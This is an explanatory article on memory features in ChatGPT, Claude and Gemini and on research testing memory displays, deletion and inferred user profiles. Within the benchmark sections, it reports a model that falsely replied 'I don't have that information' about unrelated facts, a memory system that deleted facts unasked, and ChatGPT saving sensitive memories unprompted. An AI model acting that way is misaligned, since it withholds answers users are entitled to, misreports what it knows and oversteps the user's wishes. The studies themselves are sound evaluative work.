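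The Decoder reports that the recall score rose from 41.5% for the 2024 design to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The preference score rose from 31.4% in 2024 to 71.3% in 2026, and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives 55.3% for 2025. The freshness score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, the largest gain of the three over that year.

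These are big improvements, and people who use ChatGPT for long projects would probably notice them. But even the newest system fails more than a quarter of the preference tests, so users still have plenty of errors to correct. It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from better memory, because OpenAI doesn't say in its description whether the same language model answered the questions under all three designs. A stronger model could make better use of the same notes.

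None of the tests requires a user to find or correct anything, so a system with no memory page could score the same as one that showed people every entry and its source. The preference test also assumes that the stored preference is right. If the test user is a vegetarian, a vegetarian menu counts as a success, but the same menu would be wrong for the woman who has started eating meat again. Freshness might not help her either. Software can work out from a calendar when a July trip to Singapore has ended, but a diet has no set end date. ChatGPT has no basis for revising the entry unless she mentions eating meat in another chat.

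### ChatGPT's controls in autumn 2026

According to OpenAI, users can correct the memory summary by typing into a text box or by highlighting a passage and saying what is wrong with it. The man who cancelled his trip could highlight "You went to Singapore" and write that he never went. He could also tell ChatGPT this in an ordinary conversation.

For some items he may see another option, "Don't mention this again". OpenAI says this reduces future references to the information but does not delete the original source. It would suit someone who did go to Singapore but had a miserable time and wants ChatGPT to stop bringing it up. If the belief is false, correcting it is better because that gives ChatGPT the right information.

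"Sources" may appear below a reply when ChatGPT has used personal context. It can list past chats, saved memories, files, connected emails and custom instructions, which are standing directions the user has written. Depending on the source, the user may be able to open it, correct or delete it, or mark it as not relevant. The woman could open Sources to investigate her restaurant list, and might find the chat from the spring in which she mentioned giving up meat. But OpenAI cautions that Sources may not show every factor behind a reply, so memory could still be the cause even if she found nothing there.

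Where the option is available, people can return to the old list by choosing "Saved memories" in the settings. Depending on the plan and platform, the list may include search, sorting and a version history. A version history could let someone look up the earlier wording of an entry, which is hard to do with a summary that ChatGPT keeps rewriting.

ChatGPT's temporary chats never add to memory. Until August 2026, they never used existing memories either. OpenAI then let users choose, at the start of each temporary chat, whether it should use their memories, custom instructions and plugins. By default, it still uses none of them. If a user saves a temporary chat, it becomes a regular one, and ChatGPT may draw on it later.

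Turning memory off stops ChatGPT from personalising its replies, although OpenAI says it may still use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. "Delete and turn off memory" also deletes the remembered information shown in the summary. Neither option deletes past chats, so if the man chooses the second and turns memory back on a month later, ChatGPT can read the suitcase conversation again and form a new memory of the trip.

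To remove a fact completely, he would have to delete it from the summary, from the saved memories and from every chat and file that contains it. He would also have to deal with any connected app that holds it, such as a Gmail account with the flight confirmation. Deletions may not take effect immediately, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. The next section looks at whether corrections and deletions work as described.

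### Claude went from a summary to a list

While OpenAI was replacing a list with a summary, Anthropic replaced a summary with separate topics. Claude's older memory was a single summary of a person's chats outside projects, updated every 24 hours. Claude now saves topics during the conversation, either unprompted or when the user asks it to remember something, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Some Enterprise customers still have the older version.

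Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the topics as short files that users can read, edit or delete one at a time. According to Anthropic, the list contains everything Claude remembers, a stronger claim than OpenAI makes for its summary. On paid plans, though, Claude can also search past chats, which users can read too, so a reply can include details that aren't in any topic.

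If the man told Claude about Singapore, the remark might go into a topic on his travel plans, and Claude could use it as soon as his next conversation. Anthropic doesn't describe a background process that would later change "is going" to "went". Without one, the entry can't be rewritten to say he took a trip that never happened, but it may go out of date, as OpenAI's old list did.

The new design also keeps topics after the user deletes the chat that produced them, and the user has to delete them separately. Under the old design, Anthropic removed a deleted chat from the summary, normally within a day. Keeping topics makes memory more stable, but people who delete a chat because they regret something they said in it may not expect Claude to keep a note of it.

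When Claude searches past conversations, the search appears in the current chat, and references to old conversations include citations that link to them. Anthropic describes no similar link from a topic to the chat it came from. A user who finds "prefers quiet restaurants" in a topic could edit the line, but might have to search old chats to find out why it was there.

By default, Claude doesn't save information about sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. Users can turn on a setting that allows this, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves such information. Anthropic's example is a gluten allergy that Claude should take into account in recipes. If users turn the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive information it has saved. Claude doesn't save some information, including immigration status and criminal history, even if the user asks it to.

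Users can turn off Claude's memory in two ways. Pausing it keeps the existing topics but stops Claude from using them or adding new ones, and conversations held during the pause never enter memory. Resetting it permanently deletes everything, and Anthropic says that users who turn memory on again start from scratch. Incognito chats stay out of memory and the searchable history.

### Gemini can look in the inbox

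Google's *Personal Intelligence* describes a system that draws on past Gemini chats, the user's instructions and connected Google services such as Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. If a user has connected Gmail, Gemini may find a flight confirmation for Singapore even if the user never mentions the trip. The email records a booking, but it doesn't show whether the user took the flight or whether the ticket was for somebody else.

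Users can write entries for Gemini to remember, either in the settings or in a conversation, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains. These entries are stated memories. A separate switch controls whether Gemini uses past chats, a feature that 9to5Google (2026) reported in February was coming to free users outside Europe.

Google says Gemini "will try to reference or explain" the information it used from connected services, and users can ask if it doesn't. The same applies to past chats, for which 9to5Google suggests asking "Did you use any info from past chats". This is convenient, but unlike Tutor3's explanations, it depends on the model describing its own input accurately.

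Gemini has one useful feature similar to Tutor3's red and green text. According to instructions Google published in early 2026, the "Try without personalization" option regenerates a reply without personal context. The woman could press it and see whether steakhouses appeared. This is a rough test, because it removes all her personal context at once and language models often give different answers to the same question anyway. Still, she could learn in a few seconds that personalisation might be the problem.

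Users can also turn personalisation off for a single Gemini chat, but Gemini may still use that chat to personalise others. Only a temporary chat prevents this. Google tells users who want to delete a fact that came from a connected app to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app, because Gemini may find the fact again if they do only one of these. Someone who wants Gemini to forget one email about Singapore would have to disconnect Gmail altogether, or delete the email and perhaps wait days for the change to take effect.

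Google offered an overview later than the other two companies. Android Authority's *Gemini 'Personal snapshot' will make it a breeze to review* (2026) reported in June that Google was preparing a settings option that would ask Gemini what it knew about the user and invite corrections. By November, Google's help centre listed a guide to viewing and managing a "memory summary" in Gemini. In Gemini Enterprise, Google's separate version for organisations, users can ask the assistant to save specific facts. Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory* says users can view, update or delete these facts.

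Gemini can also import what another assistant has stored. According to Google's *Make the switch*, the user pastes a prompt from Gemini into the old assistant, then copies the resulting summary of their preferences into Gemini. This saves a lot of repetition, but it can erase the record of where the information came from. If ChatGPT had inferred that someone disliked cramped seating, that inference would reach Gemini as text the user had submitted. Unless Gemini labels it as imported, it could easily be mistaken for something the user had said about themselves.

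### The designs compared

The table covers the consumer versions of the three assistants and the two older designs that some people still use. It is based on the descriptions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Design | Form of storage | What users can see | What they can edit | Are sources shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved memories (2024, still available to some users) | List of separate entries | The list | Individual entries | A saved memory may appear in Sources under a reply |
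| ChatGPT, dreaming (June 2026) | Memories that software builds from chats and other sources, and keeps updating | A summary that may omit details | The summary; users can also delete chats and files | Under some replies, possibly incomplete |
| Claude, topics (2026) | Short files, plus searchable past chats on paid plans | All topics and saved chats | Each topic | Citations for past chats; no link described for topics |
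| Claude, older design (some Enterprise customers) | One summary, updated every 24 hours, plus searchable past chats | The summary and saved chats | The summary, by asking Claude to change it | Citations for past chats |
| Gemini | Past chats, the user's instructions and data in connected apps | A memory summary, the instructions, chats and the list of connected apps | The instructions; users can also delete chats and disconnect apps | Gemini tries to explain what it used, and users can ask |

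Claude's topics come closest to the Personis tree, because a user can go through the stored items one by one. ChatGPT's Sources better connects a reply to the material behind it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a label showing whether an entry repeats something the user said or is the assistant's conclusion, a distinction that um recorded in the 1990s for every piece of evidence. A ChatGPT user can sometimes work this out by opening the original chat from Sources and reading what they wrote.

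## Do the controls show everything, and do corrections take effect?

A memory page's display is complete if it covers everything about the user that can influence the assistant's replies. Its controls are effective if using them changes later replies in the way the user asked. A page can have either property without the other. An assistant could list every entry it holds but keep using the ones its user deleted, or it could hide half its entries but apply every correction to the rest.

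The woman who no longer wants vegetarian restaurants needs the controls to show everything and her corrections to take effect. She can't correct a line she can't find, and correcting it doesn't help if Friday's list of restaurants stays the same.

### What ChatGPT's displays leave out

OpenAI doesn't claim that either the memory summary or the Sources list under a reply is complete. According to its help page, the summary may leave out a detail because it is "unsuitable", among other reasons. The page doesn't define that word, which could cover a lot. When the current system launched, OpenAI promised users only "the highlights" of what ChatGPT knows and advised anyone who wanted more to "just chat with the model".

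Details that the summary omits as less relevant can still matter, because relevance depends on the question. A shellfish allergy has no bearing on most conversations, but it matters when ChatGPT recommends a restaurant. Missing inferences are a bigger worry. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* argues that people can quickly spot a wrong fact they once stated, whereas a wrong assumption can shape every later answer and is the hardest thing to see. This is one journalist's judgement. OpenAI gives no figure for how much the summary omits, and doesn't say whether it omits inferences more often than statements.

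Sources can fill some of the gaps, but only for one reply at a time and after the reply arrives. Until the woman asks about food, she is unlikely to find the line about her diet through Sources.

### What researchers found behind advertising pages

Advertising companies offered similar pages years before chat assistants had memories, and outside researchers have run experiments to test them. Google's Ad Settings page listed interests and demographic details that Google had inferred from a person's browsing, and let the person edit them. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) compared the page with the ads using AdFisher, a program that ran automated browsers as simulated users.

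In one experiment, 500 simulated users visited the top 100 websites about substance abuse while another 500 waited. All of them then collected the ads that Google served on the *Times of India* website. Ads for the Watershed rehabilitation centre appeared 3,309 times to the first group, making up 16% of its ads, and never to the second. Yet the Ad Settings pages of all 500 users in the first group listed no interests. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment two months later, when they collected ads from the *Guardian* instead, and when all the simulated users visited ten popular websites first.

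Datta and colleagues suspected remarketing, in which a company advertises to people who have already visited its website. Watershed's own site was among the 100. So Google may never have inferred an interest in substance abuse, and the page may have listed inferred interests accurately, but it didn't fully explain why these users saw these ads. ChatGPT's summary could be incomplete in the same way if it accurately described the memories ChatGPT has built but left out an old chat that ChatGPT searched when writing a particular reply.

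Experiments like this can show that a page is incomplete, but they can't show that it is complete, because the researchers may not have tried the one behaviour that the page fails to reflect. Even a complete list may not tell people what each entry does. In another experiment, the researchers set the gender on the page to male for some simulated job-seekers and to female for others. A coaching service's ads for jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times to the men and 318 times to the women. The gender setting was in plain view, but this effect of it was not. (The result came almost entirely from one advertiser, whose ads had nearly disappeared by the time of a repeat in July.)

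Facebook explained individual ads through a button labelled "Why am I seeing this?", and its Ad Preferences page listed what it had inferred about each user. For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues collected 26,173 ads and their explanations from 35 people who had installed a browser extension. The researchers then bought ads aimed at the same people, so they could compare the targeting they had chosen with the explanation each person received.

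No matter how many attributes the researchers had used, the explanation named at most one of them. Facebook chose which one to show based on the type of attribute and how many users shared it, favouring common ones. An advertiser could therefore select people by a sensitive attribute, add a very common one, and expect the explanation to mention only the common one. Some explanations also listed attributes that the advertiser "may" have used but that the researchers had never selected.

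The Ad Preferences page had a larger gap because it showed nothing from data brokers, which sell information about consumers. Outside sources supplied 507 of the 1,121 attributes that advertisers in the United States could choose from. Andreou and colleagues also found that the page often didn't show which action had led Facebook to an inference, so people had little idea how to avoid such inferences.

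These results show that people can learn little from a display about how complete it is, though they don't establish how complete ChatGPT's displays are. "Suggested because you are vegetarian" could be true and still leave out the woman's budget, her neighbourhood and the system's belief that she dislikes noise.

### Controls that worked, and one that apparently didn't

Google's page did better at making corrections take effect. Datta and colleagues had two groups of simulated users visit dating-related websites, then removed the dating interest from the settings of one group. The group that kept the interest got 109 ads containing words such as "dating" or "romance", and the group that removed it got 34. So the control was not what the researchers called a "placebo button", at least for dating. They found no significant reduction when they repeated the test with weight loss.

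A decade later, Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, tested Facebook's "See less" ad control. They recruited 201 people and collected the ads they saw in three rounds, about a week apart. Between rounds, 74 randomly chosen participants marked "See less" for either parenting or body weight control, while the rest changed nothing. Those who used the control did not get significantly fewer ads on the topic they had marked.

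This doesn't prove that the control had no effect. In the opening round, 141 of the 201 participants saw no ads on their topic, so there was little for the control to reduce until the researchers asked them to visit relevant advertisers' websites. Those visits also gave Facebook new evidence that they were interested in the topic. But if a control stops working when someone looks at a pushchair on an advertiser's website, it has the same defect as the correction that lasted only a day under the Personis default.

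Castleman and Korolova suspect that a change in ad-targeting technology is responsible. Facebook promised that once someone marked a topic "See less", advertisers could no longer target that person by an interest in it. But Meta had also introduced AI tools that find an audience from people's past behaviour, without the advertiser naming an interest. If that explanation is right, Facebook could keep its promise and people would still see the ads, because the newer tools don't need the label that "See less" removes.

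### How one fact survives its deletion

A chat assistant has a similar weakness if deleting a line from the summary leaves its source material in place. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT whether he can drink alcohol with the antidepressant he has just started. In another chat, he uploads his doctor's letter. His pharmacy emails him about the prescription, and he has connected his Gmail account to ChatGPT. The fact that he takes an antidepressant may now be in two chats, a saved memory, the memory summary, his file library and his inbox. In 2024, OpenAI had to warn users about only two of these, the chat and the saved memory.

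If he wants ChatGPT to lose the fact, OpenAI's current instructions give him quite a lot to do:

1. Find and delete every chat that mentions the antidepressant, including archived chats. The instructions tell him to delete the whole chat, so he loses anything useful in the same conversation.
2. Delete the doctor's letter from his file library.
3. Disconnect Gmail. This prevents future access but doesn't delete chats in which ChatGPT has already used his email, so he has to look for those as well.
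4. Delete the entry from his saved memories, if there is one.
5. Delete the detail from the memory summary, if it appears there.

OpenAI doesn't prescribe an order. It makes sense to start with the originals, though, because ChatGPT can form new memories from chats that remain.

He could more easily ask ChatGPT in a conversation to forget the antidepressant. That can remove a saved memory, but it leaves the original chat in place, and the request creates another chat that names the drug. Where the setting exists, he could instead stop ChatGPT from referring to his chat history. OpenAI then schedules everything ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. He would also lose what it had learned from them about his work, cooking and holidays, but the original chats and the saved memories would remain.

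Even the full procedure may miss conclusions drawn from the prescription. If ChatGPT has inferred from it that he avoids bars, that conclusion might not include the drug's name, so a search for the name wouldn't find it. Deleting a source and everything inferred from it requires a record of which beliefs depend on which evidence.

### Forgetting and keeping quiet

"Don't mention this again" leaves the source in place rather than deleting it. According to OpenAI, so does telling ChatGPT in a conversation not to use something.

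OpenAI gives "don't bring up Stan again" as one of its examples of a preference that ChatGPT should remember. To follow it, ChatGPT has to keep some record of Stan. That is fine for a user who finds the subject painful and doesn't mind what the system stores, but it doesn't help someone who wants the system to store nothing about Stan.

A false belief can even become harder to find when the assistant stops mentioning it. Suppose the woman gets tired of reading "since you're vegetarian" and chooses "Don't mention this again". If ChatGPT drops the phrase but still uses the belief to word its restaurant searches, she gets the same list but no longer sees why. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the option also stops ChatGPT from using the belief without mentioning it.

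### HEAMS: asking memory systems to report, forget and change

Users can't inspect the memory stores behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to check whether a deletion worked, but researchers can test the separate memory systems that developers attach to their own assistants. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), from a project by Mozilla and the Quebec AI institute Mila, compared five of these systems. The team connected each one to the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and used a second model to mark most of the answers.

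Their transparency test has 320 scenarios. In a typical one, the researchers load memories on one topic from a long conversation, add up to two unrelated ones, and ask the agent what it has stored on that topic. Some questions ask where a memory came from, or which of two conflicting entries is current. In 40 scenarios the system holds nothing relevant, and the agent should say so. The marker gives 1, 0.5 or 0 for each criterion that applies. An answer that reports every relevant memory (1), gets only some of the sources right (0.5) and discloses nothing unrelated (1) would average 0.83. The system's final score is its average across all scenarios.

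To test deletion and editing, the researchers used 100 sets of conversations, each containing a chain of related facts. In the last conversation, the user changes one fact and asks the agent to forget another. The deletion question checks whether the agent still reveals the forgotten fact. The edit questions are about facts that depend on the changed one, which makes them harder than they sound. For instance, a user might say that she takes the train when she works in Leeds, drives when she works in York, and currently works in Leeds. Later she moves to the York office. The edit question would be how she gets to work, and the only acceptable answer is that she drives. An agent fails if it hedges or gives both the old and new answers.

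An agent with no memory would do extremely well on deletion, since it can't reveal what it never knew. Goel and colleagues tried one, and it passed 94 of the 100 deletion questions. To rule out this kind of success, they asked every question both before and after the user's requests and gave credit only if the agent got it right both times. Let $b_q$ be 1 if the agent answers question $q$ correctly beforehand and 0 if it doesn't, and let $a_q$ record in the same way whether it passes afterwards. Over $N$ questions, the score is

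$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} b_q a_q$$

The agent with no memory scored zero on this measure. The five memory systems, each tested on 100 deletion questions and 164 edit questions, scored as follows.

| System | How it stores information | Transparency | Erasure | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | Keeps everything word for word and gives the model as much recent text as fits | 84.00% | 0% | 0.61% |
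| MilaMem | Keeps each message as written, in a searchable store and a separate log | 82.58% | 47% | 3.05% |
| HippoRAG 2 | Links facts in a graph and retrieves the original passages | 81.61% | 0% | 3.66% |
| Mem0 | Extracts short facts | 80.66% | 0% | 2.44% |
| Letta | Uses an internal agent to maintain core notes and an archive | 65.90% | 19% | 3.66% |

The three zeros for erasure mostly reflect how the researchers connected the systems. The in-context design has no delete function. Mem0 can delete a record by its ID, but the connecting software didn't expose this function. HippoRAG 2 deletes a passage only when given its exact text, so it can't act on a request in ordinary language. A developer could build a page with a delete button on top of Mem0, but these results don't measure how well that button would work.

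The results for MilaMem and Letta are more informative because both systems could act on a request to forget. MilaMem, the researchers' own prototype, uses a language model to pick out up to five matching records and hides them from search. It still failed more than half the time, perhaps partly because of extra copies. The agent saved its answers to the earlier questions, so checking that it knew a fact could store that fact again. Even when MilaMem succeeded, the hidden records stayed in its log. The test only measures whether the agent stops revealing information, so passing it doesn't mean the information was erased.

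The best systems passed only 6 of the 164 edit questions. These scores don't show that the systems failed to record the changes, because a system could store "works in York" correctly and still fail the question about driving. It would also get no credit if the agent had been unable to answer before the change. But users need a change to carry through to its consequences. Correcting the woman's vegetarian entry is useful to her only if the restaurant suggestions change too.

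These results are limited as evidence about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Goel and colleagues tested research integrations rather than consumer products, ran each configuration once, and did not check the marking model against human judges. They made every request through conversation, whereas users of the commercial assistants can also edit or delete items on a settings page. The results do show that a system can have good recall without giving users good control. HippoRAG 2 had the best scores on questions about very long conversations but erased nothing.

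Keeping a fact out of memory may be easier than removing it later. In a separate test, the researchers gave MilaMem rules such as "Do not retain the user's health information" and had a language model screen each incoming fact. MilaMem could then retrieve at most 15.63% of the forbidden facts, compared with up to 100% without screening. Screening also reduced retrieval of permitted facts from 100% to 84.47%.

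### A stricter test of forgetting

A month earlier, a team from Tsinghua University and the social media company Sina Weibo had published *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark consists of 50 long dialogues containing 135 requests to forget, plus a second version of each dialogue with small talk in place of the requests. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it can recall that fact in the version without the request. This serves the same purpose as asking about the fact beforehand, without planting an extra copy of it.

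To pass, a system has to stop revealing the fact, even when asked trick questions, and still remember unrelated things. In most cases it must also be able to learn a new fact of the same kind. This standard is severe because one wrong answer fails the whole request. No system passed more than 2 of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none. Scores were higher, from 7.1% to 53.6%, on whether the system stopped giving out the information when asked plainly.

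The failures had several causes. The simplest system, which stores each message and searches for relevant ones, cannot delete anything, so it stored the request to forget like any other message. LangMem, with GPT-5.6 Luna as its model, also deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, such as a street address, and correctly answered only 20% of questions about unrelated facts. When the researchers skipped the memory system and gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the entire conversation, the model often protected one fact by refusing to discuss others. Of its 81 failures on questions about unrelated facts, 66 were the reply "I don't have that information."

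Replacing one value with another worked much better. With the two stronger language models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. Simple corrections therefore often work, and the very low edit scores in the Mila and Mozilla tests probably have a lot to do with dependent facts. But Xie and colleagues found that the old value usually remained and was revealed by trick questions. This would matter to someone who replaced an old address because a former partner knew it, though it may not bother someone who has changed jobs.

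### Can people simply ask what the assistant remembers?

If a summary leaves things out, users can follow OpenAI's advice and ask ChatGPT what it remembers. There is a reasonable case for relying on its answers. A store can hold years of conversations, and few people would read them all. Someone who asks "What do you think I like to eat?" can get an answer drawn from several chats, in words they understand, and then ask a follow-up question. An answer may also give a better idea than a list of what the model can use, because it depends on retrieval, as an ordinary personalised reply does, while a list might include entries that the software never retrieves. Four of the five systems that Goel and colleagues tested scored above 80% for transparency.

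Those tests were fairly easy, however, because each question named a topic. Answering "What do you remember about me?", which names no topic, would take many searches to cover a store of several hundred entries, since each search in these experiments returned ten. The scores also credit things other than finding memories, such as leaving out unrelated information.

The user's main difficulty is that an answer with omissions looks like a complete one. A man who doesn't know that ChatGPT's memory includes a dislike of cramped seating won't ask about seating, and he won't notice if a general answer leaves it out. Asking in a regular chat can also add to the problem, because the reply puts the remembered facts into a new conversation that ChatGPT may draw on later. He can avoid this by asking in a temporary chat with personalisation switched on.

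A direct view of the store shows users the entries themselves, without a language model filtering them. Users can count the entries, find ones they wouldn't have thought to ask about, and check later whether a deleted entry has come back. Some people also need the exact wording of their instructions preserved, and a summary that ChatGPT keeps rewriting is poorly suited to that. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user described treating the old list as "a lightweight configuration layer" and called the change "really disruptive".

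ChatGPT's memory summary is generated text, not a direct view of what is stored. It may omit things, so it has some of the same weaknesses as an answer in a chat. But a list of stored entries can be tedious to read and doesn't show which entries affected a reply.

Asking an assistant what it remembers is a good way to find stored entries, but it can't replace a view of them, because only the view lets a person check whether the answer left something out. The two would work well together if each remembered detail in an answer linked to its stored entry. Claude's citations already do this for past chats. With such a link, the woman could ask why she keeps getting vegetarian restaurants, open the entry and correct it. She would still have to ask for another list of restaurants to find out whether the correction had worked.

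## How does an inferred profile differ from a stated memory?

When someone complains that an assistant "remembered something I never told it to", they may mean that it saved a remark without asking, or that it saved something they never said. These complaints are separate because an assistant can save a remark without asking and still report it accurately, and a user can ask an assistant to save a conclusion the user never stated.

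| | The user said it | The assistant concluded it |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for it to be saved | A man says, "Remember that I'm allergic to penicillin." Entry: "Allergic to penicillin" | A woman says, "Look at the trips I've described and remember what kind of traveller I am." Entry: "Likes to plan trips in detail" |
| The assistant saved it unasked | A man asking about suitcases mentions that he is going to Singapore in July. Entry: "Travelling to Singapore in July" | A woman asks for lentil recipes for several weeks because a friend is staying. Entry: "Vegetarian" |

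An assistant that asked permission before every save would have asked both people in the bottom row, but only the entry about the woman was false from the start. An assistant that never made inferences would not have recorded her as vegetarian, but it would still have saved the man's trip without telling him.

### From facts to conclusions

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) describe two steps, or "hops", from a conversation to an inferred profile. The first step extracts explicit facts from a person's messages, and they equate these facts with what current assistants call memories. The second draws conclusions from those facts.

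In their example, Alice asks an assistant to help her write an email to her manager requesting sick leave. The first step yields only the fact that she wanted help with a sick-leave note. She hasn't described her job, her health or how she gets on with her manager, but a language model could make a plausible guess at all three. In a fuller version, she also mentions that she woke up with a fever again and can send some client work that night. The second step now yields "may feel work pressure while sick", with 78% confidence, and a possible ongoing health problem.

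Both conclusions could be false even though every fact here is true. "Again" might mean two bad nights in the same week, and Alice might have offered to send the work because it was already finished. She can't fix the profile by checking the facts, because she would find nothing wrong with them.

Monteiro and colleagues add that the message itself carries little information about the inferred attribute, and that the model makes up the difference from its knowledge of the world and of populations. To that extent, the conclusion describes the sort of person who writes such an email, much as Grundy's conclusions about a user called John described men in general. (Some privacy researchers use "inference" for both steps, including simply reading off an age that someone has stated, so figures for "inference" from different studies may not be comparable.)

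### A user model made of guesses

Monteiro and colleagues adapted their method from General User Models, which Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*. This software monitors what a person does on a computer, for instance through screenshots and notifications. A language model turns these observations into sentences about the person, called propositions, and gives each one a confidence value. When a wedding invitation appears on screen, the software might store "User is invited to friend's wedding" with a confidence of 1.0 and "User needs to buy or rent a suit for the wedding" with 0.4, since nobody has mentioned a suit.

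Each proposition comes with the observations behind it and a written explanation of the reasoning. When new evidence arrives, the software finds related propositions and has the language model rewrite them. In one example, the software had inferred, with a confidence of 6 out of 10, that an author periodically looked at ice cream recipes while writing. It then inferred, also with a confidence of 6, that he had sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The language model rewrote these as a stronger claim than either, "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10.

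Propositions also get a decay score, which is the language model's guess at how quickly they will go stale. The software multiplies a proposition's relevance in searches by

$$\gamma = e^{-2\alpha t}$$

where $\alpha$ is the decay score and $t$ is the proposition's age in days. Old guesses sink down the search results without anyone deleting them. (The paper is inconsistent about the direction. Its text gives "is a Ph.D. student" the maximum score because that fact ages slowly, but under the formula a high score makes a proposition fade faster.)

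Users can edit, delete or add propositions on a page in the accompanying assistant. If later evidence reduces confidence in a proposition to zero, the software keeps it for transparency but leaves it out of search results by default.

To test the accuracy of the propositions, Shaikh and colleagues had 18 people, most of them from a university, run the software on 200 of their own emails. The participants judged 76% of the sampled propositions accurate, including all those with the maximum confidence. Some were hard to get wrong, such as the proposition that a participant knew investments could lose money.

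Shaikh and colleagues describe the confidence values as well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the propositions are true. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between each confidence $p_i$ and the participant's verdict $y_i$ (1 for accurate, 0 for inaccurate):

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The system scored 0.17, where lower is better. Giving every proposition a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18 (0.76 × 0.24), so the system's values were barely more useful as probabilities than a constant. This is perhaps because it gave too little confidence to many propositions that turned out to be true. A confidence rating of 10 was still informative.

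An inferred profile can go wrong without the user doing anything. One participant found a fairly confident proposition about their interests that the software had based on a phishing email. A scammer had written the email in the hope of getting a reply, so it was not evidence of the participant's interests.

### What ChatGPT had actually saved

General User Models are a research system, whereas *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what a commercial assistant had stored. It used data from 80 regular ChatGPT users, who had obtained copies of their records under the GDPR, the European data protection law, and donated them. Sixty-five had saved memories, 2,050 in total. All of these came from the "bio" tool, which created the original saved list. The figures therefore exclude whatever ChatGPT gathered separately from chat history, and they can't be applied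 to the dreaming system that launched in June 2026.

The best-known result is that ChatGPT saved 96% of the memories without a detected request. Dash and colleagues searched the message before each memory for terms such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory", and found them in only 84 cases. This search misses requests that use other words, and the terms they list are all English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. Even if the search missed half of all requests, ChatGPT would have saved more than 90% of the memories unasked.

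The study used GPT-4o to classify the contents of the memories. It found personal data in 28% of them, and 7% contained data from the categories that the GDPR protects most strictly, usually about health. Among participants, 54% had at least one memory containing this strictly protected data, even though OpenAI's policy was for ChatGPT not to save sensitive information proactively. The 28% is probably an underestimate in legal terms, because the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which would cover almost everything in someone's account. GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators on only 74% of a sample.

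The 52% figure for psychological content makes the memories sound more intimate than they are, because the classification counted any wish, preference or goal as a "desire". Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological memories and emotions in 14%. One entry did record a fear of failure in career decisions, but an entry saying that someone wants shorter answers could also count as psychological.

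The finding that 84% of memories were "directly grounded" in what users had said is based on average word overlap. For each memory, Dash and colleagues calculated the share of its words that also appeared in the user's history. Suppose the woman with the lentil recipes had once typed "the recipe is for my vegetarian friend". Two of the three words in the false entry "User is vegetarian" would then be in her history, and if she had typed "user" in any other message, the entry would score 100%. When they compared each memory with only the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47%.

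A second test gives a better idea of how many memories were inferences. It used GPT-4o to judge how well the user's history supported each memory.

| Judgement | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

If 77% of the entries repeated or paraphrased the user and only 4% followed a detected request, at least 73% must have been things that the user said and ChatGPT saved unasked. The 96% saved unasked were therefore not all inferred, and most entries belong with the trip to Singapore in the table of four cases.

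The remainder includes some very small inferences. Someone asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT saved that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet, which GPT-4o classed as logically inferred. Someone else typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." GPT-4o rated this as weakly supported, since the request could have been for a friend's party. Most people would make the same assumption, but these examples show that Monteiro's two steps can happen at once.

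GPT-4o marked some accurate memories as unsupported because it couldn't see files that users had uploaded. It may also have marked some inaccurate memories as supported, because the history it checked included earlier memories. For example, if ChatGPT had wrongly saved that someone was vegetarian, that entry could have counted as support for a later one about meat substitutes.

Dash and colleagues also tried to prevent unwanted memories by rewording messages before people send them. Their software turned "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o judged at least 94% of the reworded versions less revealing about the user. Rewording would keep a plain statement out of the memory list, but an assistant could still infer why someone was asking.

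### Beliefs that no one writes down

An assistant can also adapt to a user based on information it never saves to a memory file. As a language model processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers, called its internal state or activations. These can contain information about the user, such as their likely age, and that information can affect the reply.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a system called TalkTuner to show people such beliefs, and described it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They worked with Llama-2-Chat, a model whose internal state researchers can inspect. To read a belief from it they used probes, which are simple classifiers that take the internal state as input. Each probe computes

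$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is a list of 5,120 numbers from one layer of the model, $\theta$ is a list of learned weights, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1. One probe might estimate whether the user is an older adult, and another whether the user has a college education. The training examples were conversations in which language models played users with a known age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. To take a reading, the software added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" (or the same for another attribute) after the user's last message and applied the probe at its final word.

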